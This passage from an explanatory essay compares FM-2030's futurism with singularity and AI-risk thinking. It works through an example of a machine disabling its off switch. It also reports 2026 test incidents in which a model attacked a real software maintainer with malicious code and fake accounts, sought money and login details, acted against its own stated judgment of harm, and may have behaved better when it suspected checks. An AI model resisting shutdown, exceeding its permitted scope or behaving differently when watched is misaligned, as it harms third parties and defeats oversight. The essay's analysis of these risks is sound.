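| Machines think better than people in every way | Around 2020 | Not by 2020, and still only in some fields |
| People choose the weather for a whole region | Early 21st century | No |
| Real poverty ends everywhere | Around the 2020s | No, hundreds of millions of people are still extremely poor |
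| US presidential elections matter about as much as the Academy Awards | 2010s or 2020s | No |
| Countries no longer exist | By 2050 | Not yet due, but governments still guard their borders |

His successful predictions deserve somewhat less credit because several of these services already existed. FM-2030 noted that some cities had electronic banking and shopping, and he listed electronic mail as office equipment. But he saw earlier than most that ordinary people would want to be connected all the time, wherever they were.

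His date for superior machines looks much less foolish now than it did in 2020, when the best language programs wrote fluent paragraphs but often got simple arithmetic wrong. AI systems now outdo nearly everyone at mathematics and do a great deal of professional programming, though they are still less dependable than good professionals at open-ended work.

Labour has not ended. More than three billion people still work, and employed Americans work nearly as many hours as they did in 1989. FM-2030 also gave little thought to how people would live without wages. In *Up-Wingers*, as quoted by Reason, he gave an assurance that automation would spread abundance "without significant redistribution of wealth". Wiener's 1949 essay was far gloomier. In the part that BeyondTHC reposts, he warned that machines could make a routine factory worker "not worth hiring at any price", and that the result would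 be cruel if society kept valuing people the way its factories did.

If machines take over a woman's job and produce more than she did, she won't get a share of the extra wealth unless she owns some of the machines or somebody pays her. FM-2030 suggested that people short of money form a network of friends who pool their incomes and take turns not working. That might pay for a year off, but it wouldn't help if all the friends lost their jobs at the same time.

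He expected leaders and borders to fade because nobody would be able to control information for long. Governments have controlled it better than he thought they would. China blocks many foreign news sites and social networks, and other states have shut down the internet during protests. Companies collect information as well as spreading it, and Mar points to the constant monitoring and marketing that people now face online. The office computers that were supposed to free workers from their managers also let managers count each worker's keystrokes.

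## How does his view compare with singularity thinkers and with worries about AI?

FM-2030 shared his biggest expectations with writers on the technological singularity, the predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or strange to foresee. Like him, they thought machines would surpass people within decades, and several hoped people would join the machines. They disagreed with him mostly about how fast the change would come and how dangerous it would be. Writers on AI risk disagree with him more deeply, because they see no reason to expect more intelligent machines to be kinder.

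### The intelligence explosion

Designing computers is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. In 1965, I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion".

How fast machines could improve themselves depends on how hard the improvements are to find. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design a successor twice as capable, and each successor designs the next in half the time. The steps would take a year, six months, three months and so on, and even an endless series would finish within two years. But if each doubling is also twice as hard to find as the one before, every step still takes a year, and if each is more than twice as hard, the process slows down. Building chips and running experiments also take time that better design can't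 always shorten.

FM-2030 accepted part of this idea, since he wrote that smart machines were already creating smarter ones. But he thought people had thirty or forty years to upgrade themselves before becoming obsolete. That timeline makes sense only if machines improve slowly enough for people to keep up.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The coming technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came after 2030. He described four ways it could arrive: computers become intelligent, large networks "wake up", links between people and computers become so intimate that the users count as superhuman, or biologists improve the human brain. FM-2030 would have welcomed all four, and the last two were close to his own programme.

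Vinge was much less cheerful than FM-2030. He thought nobody could prevent the singularity because it would follow from human competitiveness, whereas FM-2030 regarded competition as a relic that intelligent beings would drop. Vinge also counted human extinction among the possible results. He had hoped that enhancing people would be safer than building AI, since people would at least take part, but he could not convince himself. He thought enhanced individuals might form a "sinister elite", and that a mind built from nothing might be more benign than one that had grown out of "fang and talon".

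FM-2030 agreed with Vinge that human aggression is left over from our animal past, but a person who merges with a machine would still have that aggression. This is a serious difficulty for his view. He would have said that people should redesign their emotions as well, but they would have to do that before they became much more powerful, and he never said which should come first.

### Descendants or partners

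Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children. In *Mind Children* (1988), published a year before FM-2030's last book, he predicted that falling hardware costs would put human-level computing power in a personal computer by about 2030. He imagined a robot surgeon gradually moving a conscious patient's mind into a computer, which would give such people a place in the machines' future. But in *Robot* (1999) he also wrote that humanity should give its machine offspring every advantage and then bow out gracefully. Moravec saw dangers along the way and wanted laws to control robot-run companies, but he didn't consider the eventual end of biological humanity a disaster. FM-2030 could hardly have accepted bowing out himself, because he wanted above all not to die.

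The inventor Ray Kurzweil is closer to FM-2030. Kurzweil thinks the exponential growth of computing drives the change, and that people will stay at the centre of it by merging with what they build. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps his earlier dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He also thinks that people who look after themselves will start "coasting", in FM-2030's sense, by about 2030. Kurzweil supports his dates with long-run data on computer prices, which FM-2030 never did, but a steady fall in the price of computing doesn't show that anyone can build the tiny robots.

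Some accounts say that Kurzweil put the chance of a good outcome near even. The claim seems to come from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), which quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". That sets only a minimum, so he could have meant 55 per cent or 90 per cent. He was also talking about the dangers of new technology in general, including engineered diseases. Still, he admitted that things might go badly, and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. FM-2030, by contrast, told his audiences that immortality was an absolute guarantee.

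Max More moved somewhat in the same direction. His early "extropian" principles, written for the transhumanist group he co-founded, included "Boundless Expansion" and "Dynamic Optimism". By 1998 he had renamed them "Perpetual Progress" and "Practical Optimism". The new names are more modest, though More had warned against passive faith in the future from early on. A practical optimist expects good results because people will work for them, and so has to ask what work is needed. FM-2030 seldom asked this, which is perhaps what More meant when he called him more literary than academic.

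### Why almost any goal gives a reason to survive

The modern argument about AI risk starts from two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could have the sole goal of proving theorems or making paperclips. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that machines with very different goals would still have similar reasons to stay in operation, keep their goals unchanged and gather resources. Steve Omohundro had made much the same case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), warning that even a chess-playing robot might resist being switched off.

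Suppose a hospital gives a machine the single goal of cutting its waiting list to a set length within a year. The machine has a 90 per cent chance of success if it runs all year, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the managers will switch it off early, in which case it fails. Its overall chance of success is therefore 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If the machine could disable the off switch, the extra effort would lower its chance of finishing from 90 to 88 per cent. A machine whose only goal is to cut the waiting list would still disable the switch, because doing so would raise its overall chance of success from 72 to 88 per cent.

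The machine in this example isn't afraid of anything, and the calculation would be the same if its goal involved theorems or paperclips instead of a waiting list. FM-2030 saw self-preservation as a relic of fragile animal bodies, and he may have been right about humans. But a machine can have a reason to protect itself simply because it has a task. For the hospital's machine to behave differently, it would need another goal as well, such as stopping when its managers want it to.

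In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built by current methods would almost certainly kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing goals that nobody intended. Their reason is that companies train AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line, so a system may behave well in training while acquiring other goals, much as evolution rewarded humans for having children and produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. They want governments to stop the work. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, is less certain of disaster but worries about the same mechanism. Fortune reported his warning that much smarter machines with "their own preservation goals" would be like a competitor to humanity.

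Many people doubt the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), says people who make it confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, which humans got from natural selection. FM-2030 would have agreed, but the hospital machine has no wish to dominate anyone. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of AI, thinks engineers can give machines goals that include obedience and safety. This would answer the argument if engineers could do it reliably, which is the main point in dispute.

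In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow questions the second thesis. He used decision theory to work out what agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. They tended to keep their desires unchanged, leave less to chance and keep their options open, but he found no general tendency for them to preserve themselves or gather resources. He concludes that the argument gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. It is also unclear how far today's AI systems have a single lasting goal to protect, since companies train them on many different tasks and instructions.

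These replies make predictions of certain doom look overstated, but they don't justify FM-2030's confidence. That confidence depended on intelligence itself making machines friendly, and Pinker, LeCun and Gallow don't argue that it would.

### What recent models have done

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave several of them a hacking exercise with internet access on and some safety filters off. Models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software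 project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. They replayed the task with a simulator in place of the internet, and inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

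Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their statements and their actions. FM-2030 expected intelligent beings to see that aggression is harmful and give it up. These models could often label an attack as harmful, but this made little difference to what they did.

The models seem to have been trying to finish the exercise. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests, and found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. In one of them, Mythos 5 looked for money and login details that would help it complete the task. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, since a model with no known interest in money tried to get some because its task seemed to require it. But it doesn't show that the model had a goal of surviving or any private plan. Both sets of incidents also happened in hacking tests without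 the usual safeguards, so we can't infer much from them about how often a model would do anything similar in ordinary use.

Newer models do better. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time.

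That is a large improvement, and better training may explain much of it. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that recent Claude models also suspect more often that someone is checking their behaviour, which may be part of why one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, attacked less. To tell whether a model is better behaved or just better at noticing checks, researchers would have to watch it when it doesn't suspect one, and they have no easy way to do that with a model that suspects checks everywhere.

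### Would merging protect people?

Some people who take these dangers seriously have proposed merging with machines, as FM-2030 did. Elon Musk told a summit in Dubai in 2017 that people would have to merge with machines to avoid becoming redundant. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says human brains need to merge with AI*, he thought the main obstacle was bandwidth, or how fast information can pass between a brain and a computer. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that he later presented merging as an answer to the "existential threat" of AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that merging was probably the best case for humanity.

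There is a reasonable case for this. People who could think with the help of AI might understand and check what other AI systems did. They would also share the new abilities. And if the AI were part of a person, her wishes might guide it, so nobody would need to control a separate, cleverer being.

One problem is that merging may come too late to protect people. Surgeons have to fit implants one patient at a time, after years of trials, and so far they fit them to people with serious disabilities, while a company can give a new AI model to millions of people in a day. Even on Kurzweil's hopeful schedule, machines reach the human level in 2029 and brains connect to the cloud some time in the 2030s, which leaves perhaps several years when merging could protect nobody. Musk himself said in an October 2026 interview, translated in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), that humans could not keep control of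 vastly more intelligent machines, and he compared our likely position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

A faster connection may not help much either, because the brain itself may be the bottleneck. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, roughly the speed of typing, however much information their senses take in.

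The machine part might then do most of the deciding. Chess players have already tried a mild version of this. For some years after computers beat the world champion, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone. As the programs improved, the human partner had less to add, and today a player who overrules a top program usually makes the move worse. If a woman's implant made a thousand small decisions a second for her, and she could properly consider one a minute, she would review one in 60,000. She might still feel in charge, especially if the implant also affected what she felt.

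The deepest problem is that connecting an AI system to a user's brain does not give the two the same goals. If their goals conflict, the link gives the system more ways to influence her. Defenders of merging could answer that a close link would help the system learn what she really wants. It might, but the system would also need to have the goal of helping her get it, so somebody would still have to solve the alignment problem. And a system perfectly aligned with one person could be a disaster for everyone else if that person were a tyrant.

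### Merging or being replaced

In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk had used the image as a warning in a 2014 post, where he hoped that "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (quoted in Arena's *The Silicon Man*).

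The new post doesn't quite say that Musk was ready to see machines replace people, but many readers took it that way. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects their reactions, including that of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called it terrifying. People could in principle send superintelligent machines to the stars and go on living on Earth, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk was still warning about AI risks. In a December interview, also translated by Huxiu, he repeated that humans might be only a bootloader but said he was on humanity's side. Still, a bootloader has no further job once the main system is running, so the alarm is understandable.

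Torres objects that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to take over, and that trying to hand power to such beings could lead to war. Torres offers no survey to support the first claim, and a few people plainly do want a takeover. But most people have never agreed to one, and FM-2030 gave little thought to what would happen if they refused.

FM-2030 clearly wanted people to merge with machines rather than be replaced by them. Merging would let the people alive now continue with new parts and abilities, while replacement would leave intelligent machines but no people. He wanted particular people, including himself, to live into the later centuries he described, and the survival of brilliant machines would not have comforted him if everyone he knew had died. But his plan to move memory and intelligence out of the brain could blur the difference between merging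 and replacement. If the mind in the new body is only a copy, then everyone who takes that last step has been replaced, even though the copies would sincerely report that the merging had gone well.
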